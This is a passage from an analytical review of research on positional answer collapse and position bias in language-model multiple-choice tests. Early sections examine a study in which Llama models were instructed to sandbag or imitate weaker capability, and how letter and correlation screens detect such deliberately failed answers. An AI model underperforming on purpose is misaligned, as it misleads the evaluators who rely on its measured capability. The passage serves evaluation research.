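The correlations are hard to compare across instructions, because the values ρ can take depend on both accuracies. When Llama-3-8B scored 29.9% under the vague instruction, ρ could have been anywhere from −0.83 to +0.52. When it scored 9.9% under the two-step instruction, the range was only −0.42 to +0.26.

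Pohle and colleagues consider this a serious defect in a measure of dependence and illustrate it with records from Leicester's smallpox epidemic of 1892 and 1893. About 1% of the vaccinated patients died, against 12% of the unvaccinated. The phi coefficient is only 0.23, which sounds weak. Cole's coefficient, which divides the observed dependence by the largest value the totals allow, is 0.83.

With Cole's coefficient, the instructions in the instruction study stay in the same order, but the differences between them shrink. For Llama-3-8B, ρ is about five times as strong under the vague instruction as under direct inversion (−0.569 against −0.116). As a share of the strongest value possible in each case, the figures are 69% and 23%, so the ratio falls to three. Part of the apparent loss of content engagement therefore comes from the lower score itself.

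A more basic problem with using the correlation on its own is that it compares a model with its own normal answers, so it is reliable only if those answers are. A model that wrote A on every question under both prompts would get the same questions right both times, and its ρ of −1 would wrongly indicate perfect engagement. The comparison is reasonable for the two Llama models, which spread their normal answers well across the letters and scored around 40%, but not for a model like Cloe, whose normal answers had already collapsed.

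### Why +0.069 probably isn't avoidance

Llama-3-8B's correlation under the two-step instruction was slightly positive, and its 95% confidence interval (+0.027 to +0.109) excludes zero. This could be read as a faint sign that the model was avoiding correct answers. Cacioli calls the value effectively zero, and it is too small to matter much, but that doesn't explain why it differs from zero.

The positions of the correct answers probably explain this. If a model always answers I, its difficulty-accuracy correlation measures only whether the questions with I as the correct answer are easy or hard for it under a normal prompt. A correlation of +0.069 implies that Llama-3-8B normally got about 28% of those questions right, compared with about 40% of the rest.

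Another of Cacioli's results fits this closely. Under the normal prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by about 2.8 percentage points for each place the correct answer moved down the list. A straight line with that slope, passing through the overall accuracy of 38.4% at the middle of the list, gives 28.6% at I. So an ordinary position bias in the normal answers is enough to produce the positive value, even if the model wrote I regardless of the question.

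(The slope is itself a poor way to detect collapse. Always writing I produces a slope of +0.042 by arithmetic alone, and Cacioli reports +0.043. But always writing E, near the middle of the list, would produce a slope of −0.006. The study also includes a regression of accuracy on position, which the paper calls logistic. Its coefficients match these straight-line slopes, so they are presumably changes in probability and not in log-odds.)

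The same effect limits what small values of ρ can show. Always answering with the same letter can move the correlation by 0.07 in this data, which is more than the study's margin of 0.05. But this effect can't explain the correlation of −0.371 under the sandbagging instruction. Always answering E would give Llama-3-8B a correlation of only about −0.01, because its normal accuracy at E is close to its average.

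The margin also depends on the number of questions. A respondent whose answers are unrelated to difficulty would fall outside it by chance about one time in forty on a test of 2,000 questions, and nearly half the time on a test of 200.

### Was Llama-3.1-8B really ignoring the questions?

Cacioli finds no measurable content sensitivity in either model under the two-step instruction. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation was −0.007, the published accuracy suggests otherwise.

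Both models answered the same 2,000 questions, and Llama-3-8B answered I almost every time, so its score of 9.9% suggests that the letter I was correct on about 200 of them. Llama-3.1-8B got about 256 right. Even if it wrote I every time I was correct, at least 50 of its correct answers must have come from the roughly 250 questions on which it wrote a different letter. Its accuracy on those questions was therefore more than a fifth, about twice what random letters would have scored. If it wrote I without regard to the content, its accuracy on those questions was higher still, around a third.

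So on about one question in eight, something in the question seems to have led Llama-3.1-8B to choose a letter other than I, and fairly often the right one. The correlation can fail to show this because two effects cancel. Questions with I as the correct answer were somewhat harder than average for this model too, which pushes ρ up, while correct answers at other letters tend to be on easier questions, which pushes it down.

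This is an inference from rounded totals, and the individual answers, which Cacioli has published, would show whether it is correct. If it is, the two-step instruction made Llama-3-8B's answers almost entirely independent of the questions, while Llama-3.1-8B's answers still depended on them slightly.

### Two screens that agree half the time

Cacioli checks whether the letter screen and the correlation screen give the same result for each instruction. With ten options, a set of answers fails the letter screen if more than 40% of them are the same letter. It fails the correlation screen if ρ is within 0.05 of zero.

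| Instruction | Llama-3-8B: letters | Llama-3-8B: correlation | Llama-3.1-8B: letters | Llama-3.1-8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Sandbagging | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Capability imitation | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Direct inversion | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Two-step avoidance | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Least likely option | pass | pass | fail | pass |

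The screens agree on three of the six instructions for each model, but which three depends on the model. Cacioli concludes that the screens capture "partially independent dimensions" of whether a set of answers is valid.

The 50% figure can't support much of that. Llama-3-8B passes the correlation screen on every instruction, so its agreement rate is just the fraction of instructions that pass the letter screen. The verdicts on the two-step instruction are misleading. Llama-3-8B answered I on all but a few questions, yet it counts as engaged with the content because its correlation of +0.069 is outside the margin. Llama-3.1-8B counts as ignoring the content, although some of its answers evidently depended on it.

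The agreement rate is also sensitive to the thresholds. Cacioli varied them and got rates between 33% and 83%. Reworking the table shows that all of this variation comes from Llama-3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B stays at 50% throughout. Three of Llama-3-8B's values lie close to a threshold: 49.6% on E under sandbagging, 35.5% on I for the least likely option, and the correlation of +0.069.

A screen based on entropy alone would conflict with the correlation more often. Direct inversion passes the letter screen because no letter reaches 40%, but its entropies of 0.859 and 0.836 are below the 0.90 threshold. With entropy alone, every instruction except the vague one would fail for both models.

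The rows for sandbagging and capability imitation are much better evidence for Cacioli's conclusion than the overall rate is. In all four cases, the answers are heavily concentrated and the model does at least twice as well on the questions it normally gets right as on the others. When told to sandbag, Llama-3.1-8B chose G for 64.3% of its answers but still correctly answered 41% of the questions it normally gets right.

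A simple mixture shows how a model can put a large majority of its answers on one letter and still do a good deal of ordinary question answering. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B wrote G on a random 60% of the questions and answered normally on the rest. If G makes up about a tenth of its normal answers, 64% of its answers would be G, and its accuracy would be 0.6 × 10% plus 0.4 × 40.8%, or about 22%. It actually scored 22.3%. Under this mixture, the model would also keep about 46% of its usual correct answers and get 6% of the other questions right, but the real figures were 41% and 10%. So when it wrote something other than G, it wasn't always repeating its normal answer.

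An evaluator who discarded the whole answer sheet would lose that information, so Cacioli wants a measure of content as well as a letter count. The argument is sound, but this measure has problems. Comparing the two accuracies directly would avoid some of them, and sampling the normal answers repeatedly would put difficulty on an actual scale. Cacioli did average difficulty over the two models, which gives it three possible values, and no correlation changed by more than 0.031.

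### Why would a two-step instruction end in a single letter?

Cacioli offers four possible explanations. The model might be unable to break the instruction into its two operations. It might find the correct answer but fail to retain it while choosing another, perhaps because the demand for the truth and the demand to fail interfere with each other. The instruction might trigger a default preference for a letter. Or the letter might be an artefact of quantisation, the compression of the model's weights.

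For the first explanation, the study cites *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) as work on the difficulty that instruction-tuned models have with multi-step directions. But that paper deliberately tests single-step instructions, such as responding with only a letter. Lim and Lim gave 20 instruction-tuned models the same MMLU questions with options labelled by letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and counted a response as correct only if it matched the label exactly. Average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers but 42.2% with letters.

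Lim and Lim also removed the text of the options and left only the labels. With letters as labels, the models averaged 13.9% accuracy, well below the 25% expected by chance. Positional collapse can't explain a score that low, because a model that answered A every time would still have scored about 23%. The shortfall must come from responses that weren't valid labels, and Lim and Lim report many of those. Cacioli's models produced almost no invalid responses, so the failure under the two-step instruction was of a different kind.

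Research on two-hop questions is more relevant, and mostly bears on the second explanation. Answering such a question takes two facts, and the first is needed to look up the second. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that fine-tuned four models, including Llama-3-8B, on made-up facts. The models could recall each fact perfectly and combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but without written reasoning their accuracy on the combined questions was no better than chance. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier analyses of models' internals in these cases, which found that a model often retrieves the intermediate answer but its later layers don't use it.

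Cacioli's models had to respond with a single letter, so they too could not write down an intermediate answer. But the parallel is imperfect, because a two-hop question has one right final answer, while any of nine letters would have satisfied the two-step instruction. A model could also have skipped the first step and picked the option that looked least plausible.

Neither Llama model avoided the correct answers when asked to do so directly. Both scored well above 10% when told to choose the least likely option and again under direct inversion. Because they failed even with these one-step instructions, the second step alone can't explain the failure. The two-step instruction is unusual because the answers ended up on a single letter, and an explanation has to account for that.

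A default letter would explain the collapse most directly, and the main evidence for it is the match with the format-only prompt. Cacioli also argues from this match that the collapse isn't an artefact, because an artefact of the two-step condition wouldn't appear under the format-only prompt. But the same compressed model answered both prompts, so if compression had created a preference for the letter I, it could appear in both. The study used only greedy decoding, so it doesn't show how strong the preference was.

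The four explanations are compatible. A model that couldn't carry out the steps would have no answer to give, which would explain why its answers stopped depending on the questions. It might then fall back on a default letter that compression had strengthened, which would explain why the letter was I.

The design can't separate these possibilities because its only two-step instruction differs from the other five in several ways. It has an extra step, requires the model to retain an answer, refers to the model's own judgement, and uses different words. Cacioli therefore treats the role of the second step as a hypothesis, and suggests testing reworded versions of the instruction, letting the model write out its reasoning, or examining its internal activations.

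A useful further test would be to ask the model to find the correct answer and then give the next letter in the alphabet. This instruction also has two steps, but it doesn't ask the model to fail. If the answers still piled up on I, the difficulty of the steps would be the likelier cause. If the model followed the instruction, that would suggest the problem is the conflict between knowing the answer and having to avoid it. Running the original instruction on an uncompressed copy of the model would test whether compression is responsible. Larger models might well follow the original instruction.

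## When do models favour a position in ordinary tests?

Models can also favour a position in ordinary tests, though usually much less than Cacioli's models, which collapsed when instructed to fail. The broadest recent evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who compared eight models on MMLU. These ranged from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to models such as DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

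### Moving the correct answer to every position

Li and colleagues rearranged the options so that the correct answer was at A in all 14,042 test questions, and measured each model's accuracy. They then did the same with the correct answer at B, C and D, which made 56,168 prompts for each model and prompt style. The accuracy gap is the difference between the best and the worst of the four results:

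gap = max(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) − min(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

where a₁ is the accuracy with the correct answer at A, a₂ at B, and so on. A model that gets 70% at A, 62% at D and something in between at B and C has a gap of 8 points.

A model that always answers A has a gap of 100 points, while a perfect model and a uniform guesser both have a gap of 0. For a model that ignores the content, the gap is the difference between how often it picks its most used letter and its least used letter.

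Real models answer at least some questions by their content. If a model writes A on a random share of a four-option test and answers the rest without favouring any letter, its gap equals that share. At a gap of 10 points, about 33% of its answers would be A, which is hardly noticeable, and at 57 points, about 68% would be.

But a large gap doesn't always come from a favourite letter. A model could get 80% right when the correct answer is at A, B or C, but never choose D. Its gap would be 80 points, yet its answers would be split evenly over three letters, with a modal share of 33% and a normalised entropy of 0.79.

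Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams. They moved the correct answer to A, B, C or D by swapping it with the option already there, leaving the other two in place. Some models did worse when the correct answer was at D, which Lelièvre and colleagues describe as a bias against D, not a preference for A. They point out that the test can't show whether the models avoided the letter D or the last place in the list. The same limit applies to Li and colleagues' results.

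Lelièvre and colleagues also found that each model's ordinary score was very close to the average of its four results. This is expected because their answer key was nearly balanced, so the ordinary test mixed the four cases in roughly equal parts. The bias could still do harm, because a model that writes A on questions it could have answered loses marks in both the ordinary test and the average.

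### Larger models usually have smaller gaps

Li and colleagues asked the models for the answer letter directly, first with no examples in the prompt and then with five solved questions before the real one. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 8.6 | 19.8 |
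| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion, 22 billion active | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | not published | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model significantly reduces position bias, and the two ends of the table fit that conclusion. With five examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B, while GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.2 points.

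In the middle of the table, larger models did not always have smaller gaps. Without examples, Qwen3-8B had a smaller gap than all three larger Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4, which is 200 times its size. DeepSeek-V4 did worse than its predecessor, V3.2. Across the seven models of known size, the rank correlation between size and gap is −0.36 without examples and −0.31 with them. With so few models, the correlation would have to be about −0.79 to be statistically significant.

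Part of the disorder may arise because Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the five Qwen3 models are ranked by active instead of total parameters, their gaps with five examples are 56.9, 19.8, 6.2, 10.1 and 3.4, which is close to a steady fall. This ranking does little to explain the results without examples, so it's at best a partial explanation.

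Another reason large models have small gaps is that they know more answers. Suppose a model recognises the correct answer to 95% of the questions wherever it appears, and writes A on all the others. Its gap is 5 points, while a weaker model that knows 60% of the answers and also writes A on the rest has a gap of 40 points. A falling gap therefore shows that position affects fewer answers, which is what matters for the score, but not that the underlying preference has weakened.

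In these multiple-choice tests, models generally favoured the first position. Cacioli's Llama models settled on later letters, E, G and I, but Cacioli's questions had ten options and MMLU's have only four.

### Gaps are larger in other languages

Li and colleagues repeated the test on a translated version of MMLU in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. For the language comparison they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, so the figures aren't comparable with those for direct answers. (In English, this prompt made most of the gaps smaller.)

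| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
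| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The average gap over the eight models is 3.5 points in English, 7.6 in Spanish, 9.5 in Chinese, 10.8 in Japanese and 11.4 in Arabic. In 30 of the 32 comparisons, a model's gap is larger in the other language than in English.

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers used only 1,425 questions for each of the other languages, so a model with no preference could easily show a gap of about 2 points. Chance could explain most of DeepSeek-V4's results, but not GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese or Qwen3-32B's 29.5 in Arabic.

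It is hard to say why those two are so large. No language was the worst for every model, and Qwen3-32B was as stable in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish as in English. A general weakness outside English would probably have shown up in more than one language. Models may also know fewer of the answers in some languages and so fall back on a preferred position more often, and we can't tell this from a stronger preference by looking at the gap.

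### Copying the letters in the examples

Evaluators often put a few solved questions into the prompt to show a model the task and the answer format. The correct letters in those examples form a pattern, and five examples can't be split evenly among four letters. Li and colleagues suspected this pattern was the cause when the examples widened the gap for Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, isolated the effect with NonsenseQA, a test whose questions have no answer. Each of its 1,000 questions consists of five to twenty random English words, with four options of one to six random words. The researchers picked the "correct" option at random, so a model should score about 25%.

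The researchers put five solved questions before each test question and moved the correct option to the same position in all six. In one run, the correct letter was B in every solved question and every test question. A model could therefore score 100% by noticing the pattern and repeating it.

The researchers tested 13 open models with up to about 30 billion parameters and told them to think step by step before choosing a letter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 95.4% over the four positions, and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-8B averaged 95.2%. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano reached 89.1% and Qwen3-14B reached 81.1%. At the low end, Google's Gemma-3-27B got 44.4% and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B got 40.3%, both well above chance.

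Nowak and colleagues sorted the models by how they followed the pattern in the example answers. Some, such as gpt-oss-20b, discussed those answers in their reasoning. Others, such as Qwen3-8B, scored well above chance without mentioning them. A third group, including Gemma-3-27B, picked up the pattern only occasionally. Following the pattern isn't a weakness of the least capable models, because noticing it takes some skill. When the questions are meaningless, following it is about the most sensible thing a model can do.

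These scores also measure how often a model wrote the correct letter. If B is the correct answer to every question in a run, a model that scores 95% has written B on 95% of the questions, so its normalised entropy is below 0.2. The model shows positional collapse even though it is trying to answer correctly.

Neither of the usual checks would catch it if the evaluator looked at all four runs together. Each letter would have about a quarter of the answers, so the pooled entropy would be close to 1. The accuracy gap would also be small, because the examples move with the correct answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the scores ranged only from 92.4% to 97.3%.

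According to the paper's text, every model scores around 25% when the correct letters are left in their original random order, but the detailed results list scores of up to 99.4% under the heading for that order. The averages next to those scores are correct only if each covers four runs, with the "original" score as one of the four. That column therefore probably holds scores for one of the four fixed positions instead, and the text is right.

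### Does the pattern win against real content?

Nowak and colleagues ran the same test on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options. A model that follows the answer letters in the examples should score higher when those letters all match the correct one. Nemotron-3-Nano's score rose from 63.9% in the original order to an average of 88.9%, and that of a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B rose from 42.9% to 68.4%. Two other models gained about 10 points, and the remaining nine gained between 1 and 3.

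Nemotron-Cascade-8B was one of those nine. It copied the letters almost perfectly on nonsense questions but gained only 2.7 points on real ones, where it already scored 84% in the original order. It seems to have relied on the pattern mainly when the content didn't help it choose an answer. The NonsenseQA results therefore show what models can do with skewed examples, but they greatly overstate how much a skew would change the score on most real tests.

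The experiment on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is closer to an ordinary test because the researchers moved the correct answer in the test questions but left the examples unchanged. The models' accuracy varied by 3 to 12 points across the four positions and the original order. However, with only 448 questions, sampling error alone would typically produce a spread of about 5 points.

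On MMLU-Pro, the ten-option test from which Cacioli's questions come, most models did best in the original order. When the correct answer moved, Ministral-3-8B's accuracy fell from 42.0% to an average of 22.7%, and that of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 58.5% to 41.6%, even though the examples now pointed to the correct letter. Nowak and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely strongly on position.

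The drop of 17 or 19 points from the ordinary score to the average over all ten positions suggests that something about the original order of the answers helped the models. They might have seen the questions in that order during training, but the paper doesn't test this. A favourite letter can't easily explain the drop, because a model that favours C gains when the correct answer is at C and loses when it is elsewhere. Its average should stay close to its ordinary score, unless C is also the correct answer unusually often in the original order.

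Examples can also reduce a skew. In *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models on 3,132 questions in French about the regions of France, giving them no examples, one example or three. Without examples, the models that scored at chance mostly picked a single letter, and so did base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. On the researchers' index of option bias, examples cut the skew from 34.5 points to 4.8 in one base model and from 38.3 to 11.2 in another. A base model may simply need to see what an answer looks like. Examples didn't help the chance-level models, which presumably had no better way to choose.

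### Damaged models

Changes to the model itself can also push its answers towards one option. The clearest case is Cloe, the compressed model that answered A to almost every MMLU question. Malik and colleagues found no usable knowledge left in it.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared two unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using 1,273 questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon. NPO trains the model to give the unwanted material a lower probability than it did originally, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of that material.

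The researchers added a fifth option to every question: "Sorry, I don't know the answer". It was always at E.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.2% | 19.6% | 23.3% | 21.5% | 12.4% | 0.99 |
| After RMU | 9.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 62.5% | 0.73 |
| After NPO | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 94.2% | 0.19 |

The shares come from Reisizadeh and colleagues, and the entropies are calculated from them. Judged by its answer letters alone, the NPO model has collapsed almost as completely as Cloe. But E was both the last option and the only one for not knowing the answer, so the counts can't show whether the model chose it for its position or its meaning. A model that has lost its knowledge of a subject, and reports this honestly, should choose E every time.

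The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each option, not to the five letters, which makes a preference for the letter even less likely. The RMU model's other answers were also spread almost evenly over A to D, so nothing else in its results suggests a preference for a position.

CARTE, by Almeida Carneiro and colleagues, also has an "I don't know" option, and moves it to a different letter in each question. If a model keeps answering with one letter in that test, a preference for refusing can't be the reason.

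Another result for the NPO model is more suggestive. It scored 26% on the ordinary four-option version of the biology test, close to chance, and its score stayed there when the researchers drew up to 128 answers per question and counted the question as correct if any of them was right. A model that picked letters at random would almost certainly pick the correct one at least once in 128 tries, and the RMU model's score did rise with more tries. The NPO model must therefore have kept giving the same answer to the same question.

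If the model also gave the same letter to different questions, that would be positional collapse, and always writing one letter would score about 26%. But a model that had settled on a different wrong answer for each question could get the same result. The paper doesn't include the letter counts for the four-option test, which would distinguish the two.

### Placing the correct answer when writing questions

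Models also favour certain positions for the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* asked ten language models to write questions on five school subjects and on 30 BBC news articles. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, and nearly every model used D too rarely.

The table shows the share of correct answers that would have to move to another letter for each letter to be correct equally often. These figures are half the paper's bias scores.

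| Model | School subjects | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 24.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.0% | 28.5% |

When models write the questions themselves, larger ones aren't reliably better at spreading the correct answers evenly across positions. Mistral-7B had the most even answer keys of all ten models on both tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was nearly three times as skewed on both. A model that knows the answer to a test question can pick it in any position, but that knowledge doesn't help when the model writes the question, because the correct answer can go anywhere and habit can influence where the model puts it.

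The skew also depends on the subject. Spreading the correct answers in Llama-3.2-3B's keys evenly across the four letters would have meant moving 9.5% of them in biology but 55.5% in history. One letter must have held about 80% of the correct answers in history, because if two letters had each held more than 25%, at most 50% of the answers would have had to move.

The researchers then added an instruction to keep the correct letters roughly balanced, which nearly removed the skew for DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro on the news articles, though smaller models still had trouble balancing the letters. A model can even out its letters fairly easily if it tracks them over a batch of questions. During a test, however, it usually gets one question at a time, so it has no earlier answers to balance against.

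A model that writes a test whose correct answers fall too often on certain letters isn't showing positional collapse, because it isn't ignoring any questions. The uneven answer key matters for the diagnosis mainly because it can make another model's correct answers look collapsed.

### Mild bias is common and collapse is rare

The table compares on one scale the most extreme results for models answering questions. The first two shares are estimates from the accuracy gap, assuming the model writes one letter on a random part of the test and has no preference on the rest. The other shares are direct measurements.

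| Condition | Most extreme case | Answers on the most used letter |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, five examples | Qwen3-1.7B | about 68% |
| Language other than English | Qwen3-32B in Arabic | about 47% |
| All examples with the same letter, meaningless questions | gpt-oss-20b | 95% |
| Unlearning | Zephyr-7B after NPO | 94%, all on the refusal |
| Compression | Cloe | 99% |

Cacioli's screen flags a model if its modal share is above 40% and its entropy is below 0.90. Under the same assumption, a model on a four-option test would need an accuracy gap of about 33 points to be flagged. Li and colleagues report 16 gaps for direct answers in English and 32 for the other languages. Only one of these 48 gaps is that large, at 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B with five examples. Without the examples, the same model's gap was 15.3 points, which would put about 36% of its answers on the favoured letter.

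There is therefore evidence that small model size, languages other than English and skewed examples can each cause mild bias, though the evidence on size has many exceptions. But of the three cases above 90%, one needed meaningless questions and a prompt that revealed the answer, one may have been an honest refusal, and one came from a model that had lost nearly all its knowledge.

The models that scored at chance in CARTE are the best evidence that an undamaged model can come close to collapse on a meaningful test. They were small, answered in French, and evidently knew very little about the regions of France. None of these studies found near-collapse in a large, undamaged model that could answer the questions.

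## Does reasoning before answering remove position bias?

Li and colleagues also tested their eight models with written reasoning before the answer, and most of the accuracy gaps shrank. In *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026), Xiao Wang reports that a model's position bias grows with the length of its reasoning. Both findings can be true because Li and colleagues compared averages with and without reasoning, while Xiao Wang compared questions within one model, and models tend to reason longest about questions that are hard for them.

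### Step-by-step prompts and smaller gaps

To get written reasoning, Li and colleagues either added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt or put five solved questions, with their reasoning written out, before the test question. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | No examples, direct | No examples, reasoned | Five examples, direct | Five examples, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
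| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Reasoning reduced the gap in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The average gap fell from 8.0 to 3.5 points without examples and from 14.5 to 2.9 points with them. Qwen3-1.7B improved the most. If it gave the same letter on a random subset of the questions and had no preference on the rest, that letter's share of its answers would have fallen from about 68% to 29%.

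When the prompt contained examples, reasoning increased GPT-5.2's gap from 2.2 points to 8.1. The increase is far too large to be luck, since each accuracy comes from 14,042 questions and chance would typically produce a gap of half a point or less. Li and colleagues describe the bias in this condition as consistently low and don't explain the exception. Reasoning alone probably isn't responsible, because GPT-5.2's gap was only 3.6 points when it reasoned without examples. Something about the worked examples may have caused the increase.

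Li and colleagues also call thinking models, their term for reasoning models, nearly immune to position bias. Their multiple-choice evidence comes from two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, each tested with thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, V3.2's accuracy became more even across positions. V4's accuracy was already nearly even with thinking off, so it had little room to improve, and its overall accuracy was lower with thinking on. A clear improvement in one model is weak evidence for a claim about thinking models in general.

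A step-by-step prompt doesn't always remove position bias. Qwen3-32B had a large gap in Arabic and GPT-5.2 had one in Chinese, both with such a prompt. Li and colleagues didn't report results for direct answers in those languages, so the gaps might have been even larger without reasoning.

Another of their experiments suggests how reasoning could help. A model had to answer a question from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the researchers varied that document's position in the list. Accuracy was again more even across positions when the model reasoned first. They then took 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning and classified what had gone wrong without it. In 38% of cases the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had missed the most relevant one. The rest had no clear cause. Perhaps reasoning also makes a model compare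 answer options more carefully, though four short options are much harder to overlook than one document among 20.

### Better answers leave less room for bias

A smaller gap doesn't have to mean a weaker preference for a letter. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate how often the order of the options changes a model's choice from where those changing answers land. They ask every question once per rotation of its options, so that each option appears once at each letter. If a model picks the same option every time, its answers to that question fall once on every letter and can't make the totals uneven. Only questions on which the choice changes can do that. Their share of the test is the flip rate, and

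unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the answers to flipping questions

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letter shares. This is an exact identity. A model could halve its overall unevenness by changing its mind half as often, even if it favoured the same letters just as strongly whenever it did.

Accuracy also limits the flip rate. Every flipping question produces at least one wrong answer, so with k options and an average accuracy A over the rotations,

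flip rate ≤ k × (1 − A)

With four options, a model that averages 95% accuracy across the rotations can flip on at most 20% of the questions. The accuracy gap can't exceed the flip rate under these rotations, so it is at most 20 points. If reasoning corrects enough wrong answers, the gap has to shrink, whether or not the model's preference for certain positions changes.

Across 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. The unevenness within the flipping questions correlated only weakly with accuracy. The limit that high accuracy places on flipping doesn't fully explain the strong correlation, which persisted where accuracy was too low for that limit to matter. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, likewise argues that high scores can hide a preference, and offers a tool that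 runs each question with its options in every possible order.

### Shuffling the law-school test

Near-perfect scores also make the shuffling test in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* harder to interpret. Eight reasoning models answered 1,037 five-option questions from past law-school admission tests, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. The table shows six of the models. The two small models at the bottom learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

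| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Right only in original order | Right only when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 |

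No model's accuracy changed significantly, but the two small models switched between right and wrong answers on 30% and 25% of the questions. The paper treats the balance between gains and losses as a sign that these changes were random and not driven by position.

Finding as many questions right only before the shuffle as right only after it doesn't show that a model lacks position bias, because random shuffling produces the same balance in a model that chooses answers only by position. On a five-option test with a balanced key, a model that always wrote C would get about 16% of the questions right only in the original order and another 16% right only after the shuffle. The letter counts are better evidence. None of the eight models spread its answers significantly unevenly over the five letters, which rules out a strong overall preference for one letter.

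Much of the small models' instability was probably ordinary sampling variation. When the researcher asked each question five times, one model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of the questions, and the other on 45%. So a long chain of reasoning was not enough to make a small model's answers stable, even when the options stayed in the same order.

The study can't show whether reasoning removed a bias from the large models, because it didn't shuffle the options with reasoning turned off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 still scored 95.5% and 95.4% without reasoning, so they may have had little position bias to remove.

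### Why would longer reasoning go with more bias?

Xiao Wang found that longer reasoning went with more position bias in 12 of 13 configurations (partial correlations of 0.11 to 0.41). DeepSeek-R1's bias score was only 0.019 overall, but 0.071 on the quarter of questions where it reasoned longest.

A hypothetical example shows how this can fit with the averages in Li and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a model finds three quarters of the questions easy and reasons briefly about them, but finds the rest hard and reasons about them at length. The table gives the share of questions on which the model's choice depends on option order.

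| Questions | Direct answers | Reasoning always helps | Long reasoning does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, short reasoning | 10% | 2% | 2% |
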